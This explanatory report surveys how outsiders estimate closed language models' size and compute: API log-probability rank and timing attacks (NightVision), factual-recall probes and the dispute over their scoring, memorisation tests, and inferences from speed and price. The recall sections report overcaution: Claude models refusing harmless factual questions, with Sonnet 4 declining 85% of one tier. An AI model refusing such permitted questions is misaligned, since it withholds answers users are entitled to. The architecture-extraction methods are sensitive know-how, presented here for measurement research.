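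The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average across 32 open models. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The average error was lower for mixture-of-experts models, at 9%. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were for some dense models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, even with a million samples per prompt, the program looked for the bend between positions 1,655 and 3,077, far below the true value of 4,096, because the common set had not captured enough of the model's dimensions. This is a concern for frontier models because no model in the test had a hidden dimension above 4,096, and V4-Pro's is 7,168.

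### Estimating depth from response times

Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. For very long prompts, most of this work consists of attention's comparisons between tokens. The work in each layer then grows with the hidden dimension and with the square of the prompt's length, ℓ. For a model with *L* layers, the response time *T* is roughly

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

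The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues found them by timing models whose dimensions and layer counts they knew. They then timed the target model on prompts of many lengths, requesting one output token each time, and solved for *L*. For example, if a reference model has 32 layers, and the response time of a target with the same hidden dimension rises 1.5 times as steeply with prompt length as the reference model's does, the estimate is 48 layers.

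The number of layers leads to a parameter count if one assumes a typical dense design. With the proportions of Llama 3, each layer has about 13*d*² parameters, and the tables for reading and producing tokens add 2*Vd*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary:

$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct. For V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, the second term gives 9.4 billion, while the model has 284 billion parameters in total. An outsider who knew V4-Flash's hidden dimension and depth exactly would still underestimate its size by a factor of about 30, because the formula doesn't include its experts. Ellis and colleagues took each layer's proportions from a registry of known models where they could, but this isn't possible for a model whose design is secret.

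For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were wrong by about 53% on average. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were off by about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. For smaller models, errors often exceeded 100% because attention did not account for enough of the response time.

The 53% figure also applies only when the researcher already knows the correct hidden dimension. When the team used its own estimates instead, the average errors for the larger models were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an error of 65% means an estimate of 2.8 billion or 13.2 billion.

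Timing is also harder on a commercial service than in a laboratory, because the researcher doesn't know the hardware and other customers' requests affect the speed. Ellis and colleagues partly addressed the unknown hardware by calibrating between two types of Nvidia chip, which left an average error of about 50%, but they did not test varied serving conditions. The formula also fails for some newer designs. In most layers of the Qwen 3.5 models, computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square, so these models needed a different β.

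Caching can also distort the measurements. Providers store the results of processing a prompt so they can skip the work if the same text arrives again, which would make a repeated test look much faster than it should. OpenAI lets programmers turn caching off for GPT-5.6 and later models. For other models, a researcher could start each prompt with different text.

### What NightVision would cost

Ellis and colleagues found that their method, NightVision, needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for models with billions of parameters. At a dollar per million tokens, that is $200,000 for one model. They typically needed about twice as many tokens, and their largest runs used around 8 × 10¹¹. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method would have to get within 30% of the true hidden dimension. Almost all of the cost comes from the common set, since the timing stage takes only 10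 million tokens, or $10 at the same price.

The cost depends heavily on the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens at launch. If each request uses about 40 tokens, all but one of them input, 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost about $22,000 on Luna. GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much, or about $440,000 for the same number of tokens. With reasoning off, both models seem to allow the settings that NightVision needs.

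A research group could afford the lower figure, but it would have to send 5 billion requests, which would take 58 days at 1,000 per second. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can return up to 128 samples per request, which would reduce the number of requests and input tokens if the chosen model supports it. The provider could still easily notice millions of requests of random characters and block the account.

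For that price, the researcher would get a rough estimate of the hidden dimension and a parameter count that could be badly wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. The main evaluation used open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the team controlled the hardware and knew the correct values. NightVision is good evidence that limiting an API to one log-probability per token doesn't completely hide a model's architecture, but it is not yet a practical way to measure a frontier model.

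### When an API returns no log-probabilities

NightVision's first stage doesn't work on GPT-6 Astra, because the API returns no log-probabilities. A researcher could in principle estimate probabilities by counting how often each token appears, but measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 3% would take about 100 million samples for each prompt, because the token has to appear about 1,000 times. That is a hundred times as many samples as in NightVision's largest runs.

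Reasoning creates a more basic problem because the model writes different hidden text before each answer, so its first visible token follows a different context in every sample. The counts would then mix many probability distributions, and the rank of the resulting table need not equal the hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen models that allowed it, but GPT-6 Astra's users can't.

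Outsiders can still measure response times, but these alone give only the product of depth and hidden dimension. A product of 131,072 would fit a model with 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096, or one with 64 layers and a dimension of 2,048. By the formula above, the wider model has about twice as many parameters in its layers. To estimate the size of such a model, outsiders need other evidence, such as how many obscure facts it can recall.

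## Estimating size from the facts a model recalls

A language model can't deduce the year a small town was founded, so if it gives the right year, its parameters must contain that fact in some form. Because a given number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, recall of obscure facts gives some indication of a model's size. Outsiders can measure this recall through any API that returns text, even if it doesn't return log-probabilities.

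### How much a parameter can store

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, illustrates the limit with founding years. A founding year could plausibly be any of about 500, so storing one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512). Experiments that Li cites suggest that a parameter can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so each founding year takes up between two and five parameters. If a model knows *F* facts of *b* bits each, and a parameter stores *c* bits, the number of parameters *N* must satisfy

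$$N \geq \frac{Fb}{c}$$

This bound is almost useless when applied directly to a test, because a model would need only 6,300 parameters (1,400 × 9 ÷ 2) to store the answers to 1,400 questions about founding years. An outsider has to treat the questions as a sample of the far larger number of facts the model knows, and use models of known size to measure how recall grows with size. The bound is a reason to expect recall to grow with size, but the size estimates come from statistics.

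Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. Li tested whether models recognized 345 computer scientists and found that two measures of academic influence, citations and the h-index, explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Models recognized researchers known for a very popular software tool at least 86% of the time, whatever their citation count, presumably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. Two models of the same size can therefore score differently if they were trained on different data.

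### 1,400 questions in seven tiers

Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, published the method in April 2026 and later revised it. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones, since a model can't write questions about facts it can't recall. Another 557 came from the public database Wikidata, and 345 are about the computer scientists. Li added the remaining 97 to balance the easier tiers.

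Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly but Qwen 3 32B doesn't. None of the six can answer the questions in tier 7. The last three columns of the table show the share of each tier that three closed models answered correctly without extended thinking.

| Tier | First reference model to answer | Example | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
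|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 96% | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 95% | 77% | 41% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 67% | 33% | 13% |
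| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. For a question about a computer scientist, the tested model must name the person's field and something checkable, such as a paper or a co-author, to earn the full point. The field alone earns half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. Questions about computer scientists make up 259 of the 600 in the three hardest tiers, so a model trained on a lot of academic text could score higher without being larger.

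### Turning a score into a size

Li gave the test to a calibration set of 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Here *A* is the score and *N* is the total number of parameters in billions. The fitted values are α = 0.159 and β ≈ 0.242, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). In each tier, the share of correct answers climbs from near zero to near 100% over a different range of sizes. These ranges follow one another, so the average over all seven tiers rises fairly steadily.

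To estimate an unknown size, one turns the equation round:

$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to that power gives an estimate of about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. The 90% prediction interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

Li checked the method by removing each open model in turn, refitting the line and estimating the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%.

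GPT-5.5's size is probably harder to estimate than most of these. The estimate is nearly three times the size of the largest open model in the calibration set, and only the DeepSeek and Kimi models in that set reach a trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 also answered almost every question in the first five tiers, so its lead over the open models depends mainly on tier 6, where those models are of little use for calibration.

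For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense because any expert can store facts, even one the router rarely picks. The test therefore partly reflects the experts that NightVision's formula leaves out.

### Refusals and Claude Opus 4.8

Small changes in a model's score greatly change its estimated size. One point of accuracy changes the estimate by about 16%, because 10 to the power 0.01/0.159 is 1.16. Five points change it by a factor of about 2, so if a model declines to answer 5% of the questions when it could have answered them all correctly, its estimated size is about half what it would otherwise be.

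Refusals probably explain why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion parameters, when the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 trillion. The two models did almost equally well in the easiest tiers, but the share of correct answers in tier 5 fell from 77% to 41%. That fall alone took 5 points off the overall score and halved the estimate. Li attributes the decline to refusals, which are much more common in the later Opus models. The tier scores can't confirm this, because a smaller model would also lose the obscure facts first.

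Tests of the same model in two modes are better evidence that behavior can distort the estimate. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% without extended thinking and 70.7% with it. By Li's formula, these scores correspond to about 100 billion and 850 billion parameters, though the model has the same number of parameters in both modes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, was estimated at 181 billion without thinking and 2.2 trillion with it. Its estimate without thinking was far below the 1.5 trillion estimated for V4-Flash, which actually has 284 billion.

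Extended thinking usually matters less than this. Across 30 pairs of tests, it raised the score by 2.3 points on average, though the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by Google Research and the Technion that found GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Even a model that never refuses may therefore have stored more facts than its direct answers show.

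Li left some open models out of the calibration set because they refused extremely often or because post-training had degraded their recall. Excluding them makes the line fit better, but it also makes the 90% intervals too narrow for closed models, since outsiders can't tell which closed models should be excluded for the same reasons. The interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 74 to 753 billion parameters, and the true figure could well be higher. Li advises treating estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

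### The dispute over the first version

In the first version of the paper, Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. The figure circulated on social media. Two researchers, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, reran Li's code and found that it didn't match the paper. According to the paper, a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero, a step called flooring.

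Suppose a small model gets 10% of a hard tier right and 60% wrong, and refuses the rest. Its score for that tier is −50%. Flooring raises this to zero, which adds about 7 points to the model's average over the seven tiers. Large models get fewer negative scores, so they gain less. Flooring therefore makes the fitted line flatter, so the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size.

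Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about a researcher who shares a name with another, which left it unclear who was meant. After they corrected both problems, α rose from 0.147 to 0.281, so ten more points of accuracy multiplied the estimated size by 2.3 instead of 4.8. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't present this as a confident estimate, and their line fitted the open models less well than Li's had (R² of 0.815 against 0.917). They concluded that the results depended too much on choices about scoring.

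Li largely agreed in a public reply and said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review before publication. Li also re-estimated the size of GPT-5.5 under different penalties, with and without flooring, and with two calibration sets. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that no point estimate was reliable and that the method could not yet establish the size of a closed model.

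In the revised paper, Li drops the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and flooring them makes no difference. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions and now gives an interval with each estimate. An AI agent again ran the experiments and wrote the text under Li's direction, and there are still signs of carelessness. One passage names Nemotron 70B as the worst overestimate, at 490 billion parameters, but the full results table lists its estimate as 86 billion.

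Dropping the penalty for wrong answers leaves researchers less room to tune their results, but it doesn't show that the new rule gives the right sizes. If wrong answers lose half a point and negative scores are allowed, the line fits the open models almost equally well (R² of 0.905 against 0.910), but the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.2 trillion parameters instead of 4.7 trillion. The calibration set can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. In an earlier reply, Li had estimated GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion, also without a penalty. Removing the doubtful questions changed the frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must come from something else, such as changes to the remaining questions or the calibration set.

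### What survived

Both sides still accept that recall of obscure facts grows steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. They also agree that newer models don't store more facts per parameter. This matters because outsiders estimate a new model's size by comparing it with older models. On reasoning tests, developers have been getting the same results from smaller and smaller models. According to one estimate, the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the same were true of factual recall, a recent closed model would look much larger than it is.

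Li looked for this effect in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, the score rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law would imply 1.29 points per month. Sturgeon and Chan tested the equivalent result in the first version in several ways, including with separate adjustments for each developer and model family, and it held in every test.

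They were less impressed by the advantage of total over active parameter counts. Most of the mixture-of-experts models in the calibration set had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. The typical errors were closer than the R² values, at a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

The revised method can distinguish models of very different sizes. For example, GPT-5.5's score would be very hard to explain if the model had only 100 billion parameters. But the interval for GPT-5.5 starts at 1.5 trillion, so the test doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

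### Predicting the next word of famous texts

A method from May 2026 uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution and asked for the next word. The method assumes that sufficiently famous texts appear about equally often in the training data of every large model, and that a model's size affects its accuracy on them more than any other difference between models does.

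Nikolić used 37 famous texts and four obscure recent ones, with fragments of six lengths from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, Nikolić tested 100 random positions and phrased the request in five ways at each one. A position counted as correct if any of the five replies was right. This method takes 123,000 requests per model, compared with the billions that NightVision needs.

The results for each model consist of 444 numbers: its accuracy on each famous text at each length, and how far that accuracy exceeds its average on the obscure texts. A standard technique called principal component analysis reduces these to a single score, *z*, chosen to separate the models as much as possible. For 19 dense models of known size, Nikolić fitted the relation

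$$\hat{N} = 41.18\, e^{0.62z}$$

with *N* again in billions. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. Halving the estimate therefore gives a lower bound.

Nikolić calculates a second lower bound by comparing the unknown model with each dense model, text by text. If two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to lead on any text. To test this, Nikolić randomly reverses the leads many times and counts how often the total lead is at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić concludes that the unknown model is larger than the dense one. About 90% of these conclusions were correct for pairs of dense models. The final estimate is the higher of the two lower bounds.

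The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Models agree closely on which famous texts are easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, but that might be because some texts use more predictable language. The correlation for the obscure texts was only 0.43, which Nikolić takes as support for the assumption. But with only four texts to rank, a low correlation could easily be due to chance.

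Nikolić then tested 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and 15 of the 16 lower bounds were below the true size. Nikolić reports that all 16 were, at 11% to 86% of the true size, but the highest percentage is based on the wrong size for WizardLM-2 8x22B. Nikolić lists that model as having 176 billion parameters, apparently by multiplying 8 by 22. It is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion, as Li's table correctly states. The total is smaller than 8 times 22 billion because the experts share the rest of the model. Nikolić's bound of 151 billion is therefore slightly too high.

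The table compares the bounds for some closed models with Li's estimates. Li's figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is calculated from its score of 51.1%. For the other models, Li reports whichever mode scored higher.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
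| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 15–157 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion | 330 billion–3.4 trillion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |

Li's test gives a much lower estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 than Nikolić's method does, probably because Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, whereas the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. A model has less reason to refuse a request for the next word of *Hamlet*, and Nikolić's method gives it five chances to answer. The gap supports Li's view that estimates for the more cautious Claude models are too low.

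Several of Nikolić's bounds are the sizes of models used for comparison. The largest dense models in the set have 405 billion parameters, and Cohere's Command A has 111 billion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 share a bound because both did significantly better than Command A, but they aren't necessarily the same size. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger, but the results are too weak to show this. The estimates behind the two bounds are 122 and 163 billion, and the same method put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, at 198 billion.

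The method also requires models to answer without reasoning first, since reasoning could improve their guesses. Nikolić therefore had to exclude Google's Gemini Pro models and would have to exclude GPT-6 Astra too. Li's questions work with reasoning models because a grader looks only at the final answer.

### Checking the estimates against Grok

Elon Musk's statements about the Grok models provide a rare check on size estimates for closed models. He gave 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and he confirmed about 500 billion for Grok 4.20 to the site NextBigFuture, according to gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender* (2026). Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives the same size for the Grok model in service that June, though this may also come from Musk. Li didn't use any Grok model to fit the line.

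| Model | Stated size | Li's estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 642 billion–6.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 619 billion–6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | About 500 billion | 689 billion | 215 billion–2.2 trillion |

All three intervals contain the stated size, and the estimates are off by factors of only 1.4 to 1.5. But intervals this wide make the test easy to pass. Someone who skipped the questions and guessed a trillion parameters for every model, with the same factor-of-3.2 margin in each direction, would get an interval from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion, which also contains all three stated sizes.

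The order of the estimates is slightly better evidence. Li's method correctly puts Grok 4.20 well below the other two, but by a factor of about 3, while Musk's figures imply a factor of 6. Musk said Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model of the same size, so they may count as one case instead of two. To reliably distinguish a model with 3 trillion parameters from one with a trillion, the method would need a margin of error below a factor of about 1.7 in each direction, roughly half its current margin.

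## Estimating size and training compute from speed, price and benchmarks

Most published guesses about the size of closed models are based on test scores, speed and price, which any customer can see. The research institute Epoch AI has done much of this work and also estimates training compute. These estimates cost far less than NightVision's, but they depend on assumptions about things developers keep secret.

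### Matching benchmark scores

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed test scores for models of eight sizes. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI ran OpenAI's four API models through some of the same tests and looked for the size with the closest scores. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, the API model curie scored 68.5%. The paper's models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters had scored 67.4% and 70.9%, so 6.7 billion was the closest match. Gao inferred 350 million parameters for ada, 1.3 billion for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci, and called the evidence suggestive but not ironclad.

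OpenAI's later model index lists the same figures for curie and davinci, and 1 billion for babbage. Gao's method worked because OpenAI had trained all eight models in the paper on the same amount of the same data, so they differed mainly in size.

Benchmark scores can mislead about size when the models compared come from different years. Erdil (2024) pointed out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that by December 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better than the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a leaked figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, someone who assumed that Llama 3.3 was as large as GPT-4 because it scored as well would overestimate Llama 3.3's size by a factor of about 25. Developers had learned to train small models on far more text and on the outputs of larger models. Epoch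 AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

### How speed limits the active parameter count

To generate a token, a server has to read every active parameter from memory. If its chips can together read *B* bytes per second, and a user receives *r* tokens per second, the server can read at most *B*/*r* bytes per token. With *p* bytes per parameter, this gives

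$$N_{\text{active}} \leq \frac{B}{r\,p}$$

Eight Nvidia H100 chips, at 3.35 terabytes per second each, can read 26.8 terabytes per second. At 100 tokens per second, they can read at most 268 gigabytes per token, or 268 billion active parameters at one byte each. If the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 536 billion.

Real servers fall well short of this limit. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that chips sustain 75% of their stated bandwidth. The chips also have to combine partial results about four times per layer, which by Erdil's figures takes about 13 microseconds each time on eight chips. For a model with 60 layers, this takes up about 3.1 of the 10 milliseconds per token. In the other 6.9 milliseconds, the chips can read about 138 gigabytes, half the theoretical limit.

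These delays also explain Erdil's rule of thumb that, for dense models on similar hardware, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. A model that runs twice as fast as another should therefore have about a quarter as many parameters. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

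The limit is too low if the server produces several tokens each time it reads the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If three tokens are accepted per check on average, the limit in the example triples to 804 gigabytes. Erdil calculates that this technique can double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost, so outsiders should assume that providers use it.

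The hardware matters even more. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, at 8 terabytes per second each, could read 5.8 terabytes per token at the same output speed. That limit is more than 100 times the 49 gigabytes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's active parameters take up at one byte each, so it is almost useless for estimating the active parameters of a model of that kind.

Long prompts make the limit looser but still valid, because the server must also read stored results for all the earlier tokens. Mistral Large 2, for example, has 123 billion parameters, which take up about 244 gigabytes at two bytes each. With 100,000 tokens of context, each request adds 36 gigabytes of reading per generated token, so a server handling seven or more requests at once reads more data from stored results than from the parameters. Short prompts therefore give the tightest limit.

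None of this gives the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. A server handling a single request reads only the experts that the router picks. But providers process many requests together so that they can share each read of the weights, and different requests need different experts. V4-Pro uses 7 of its 385 experts per token in each layer. If the router chose experts at random, a batch of 200 requests would use about 97% of them, and the server would read nearly the whole model at every step. An outsider who knew the hardware and the batch size could estimate the total, but providers rarely publish either.

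Providers also change the speed of a model without changing its size. OpenAI describes its work to speed up serving as a continuous loop of measuring and improving. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens, or $50 in a fast mode, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. An outsider comparing the two modes would infer a smaller model from the fast mode's speed but a larger one from its price.

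The time to the first token, which NightVision uses to estimate depth, also gives clues about the kind of attention a model uses. In 2026 Epoch AI timed several models on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each added token increased the time by more as the prompt grew, as expected with ordinary attention. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time rose almost linearly. The data for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to tell. Anthropic probably uses a kind of attention in Sonnet 5 that needs less compute, so NightVision's formula, which assumes ordinary attention, would not work on it.

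Epoch AI's measurements also show how hard it is to infer a model's size from its timing. The part of the delay that grows in proportion to the prompt's length was 11.6 seconds per million tokens for Sol and 5.5 for Terra. Sol may have twice as many active parameters, or OpenAI may run it on half as many chips. GPT-6.1 Sol took 77% longer than GPT-6 Sol on the shortest prompts but 13% less time on prompts of 850,000 tokens, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about which model is larger depending on the prompt length tested.

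### Price and the unknown margin

Erdil's 2025 calculations also give the cost of serving a model. Suppose eight H100s rent for $2 an hour each and serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at 61 tokens per second per user. They produce about 12.7 million tokens an hour for $16, or $1.26 per million, close to the $1.31 that Erdil's full model gives. A researcher can run the calculation backward to estimate a model's size from its price.

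Price indicates the size of open models fairly well, because many companies sell access to the same weights and competition keeps prices near cost. Erdil found that two Llama 3 models sold for less than twice the cost of renting the chips to run them. Only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model, so its price can stay much further above cost. Erdil calculates that GPT-4 cost $4.53 per million output tokens to serve, using the leaked architecture and assuming efficient serving. In late 2024 OpenAI was charging $60 for the original version, about 13 times as much. Someone who assumed that the price was twice the cost would have put the cost at $30 and greatly overestimated the model's size.

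In 2024, Erdil used price and speed to estimate the sizes of two closed models. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million. Erdil calculated the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, and found that a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size would match GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil therefore estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters, but said this could easily be wrong by a factor of 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million output tokens, so Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion.

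Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed these figures. The estimate for GPT-4o also depends on GPT-4's leaked size, which may be wrong. If GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion parameters, an eighth of that would be 150 billion. Erdil thought it about 80% likely that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, but outsiders cannot check this for GPT-5 or Claude 4 because their sizes are secret too.

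Musk's figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.5 can be used to estimate the size of Claude Opus 4.8 from its price. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25. If price were proportional to size, Opus 4.8 would have about 3.8 trillion parameters by the input price and 6.3 trillion by the output price. The gap between these estimates shows that the companies set prices differently. Musk's company was also advertising Grok 4.5 as a bargain, so it may have accepted a lower margin.

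The Memo newsletter's *Special edition* (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 5 trillion parameters, based on prices, the known Grok sizes, and estimates of chip supply and demand. Li's factual-recall test gave 1.6 trillion for the same model, with an interval that reaches 5.1 trillion, so the two estimates are barely compatible. Price is the weaker evidence here because a high margin makes a model look larger, and Anthropic's margin is unknown.

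### Training compute from hardware and spending

If a developer discloses the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*), the formula 6*ND* gives the training compute. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, researchers can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed the run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs.

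For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures of about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a utilization of one third, 95 days of training gives

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is also Epoch AI's estimate, though it relies on secondhand reports.

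Outsiders can also estimate training compute from spending instead of chip count and training time. Anthropic told a writer in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). At the rental price and chip speed used earlier for a training run, 30 million dollars buys about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI used Anthropic's statement to make this estimate, so the statement can't also count as confirmation.

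### Training compute from benchmark scores

When researchers know neither the hardware nor the cost, they can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI took models with known training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model with unknown compute, it found the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median.

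The curves flatten near the top, so this works poorly once a model has almost mastered a test. Suppose the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

where *m* sets the test's difficulty. Around a score of 50%, one extra point raises the estimated compute by about 5%. Around 95%, it raises the estimate by more than 25%.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and then estimating their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure, probably because DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to train. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be roughly checked against its reported cost. Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about 50 million dollars at the prices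 above, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost a few tens of millions.

Reasoning models made benchmark scores an unreliable guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of a $20 million pretraining run could match a model with $200 million of pretraining. It concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Epoch AI therefore doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models, which now include nearly every frontier model.

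### Confidence labels and recent estimates

Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, with each label representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP uses "high-precision" and "low-precision", apparently in place of "confident" and "likely".

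| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
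| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, hardware and company statements |

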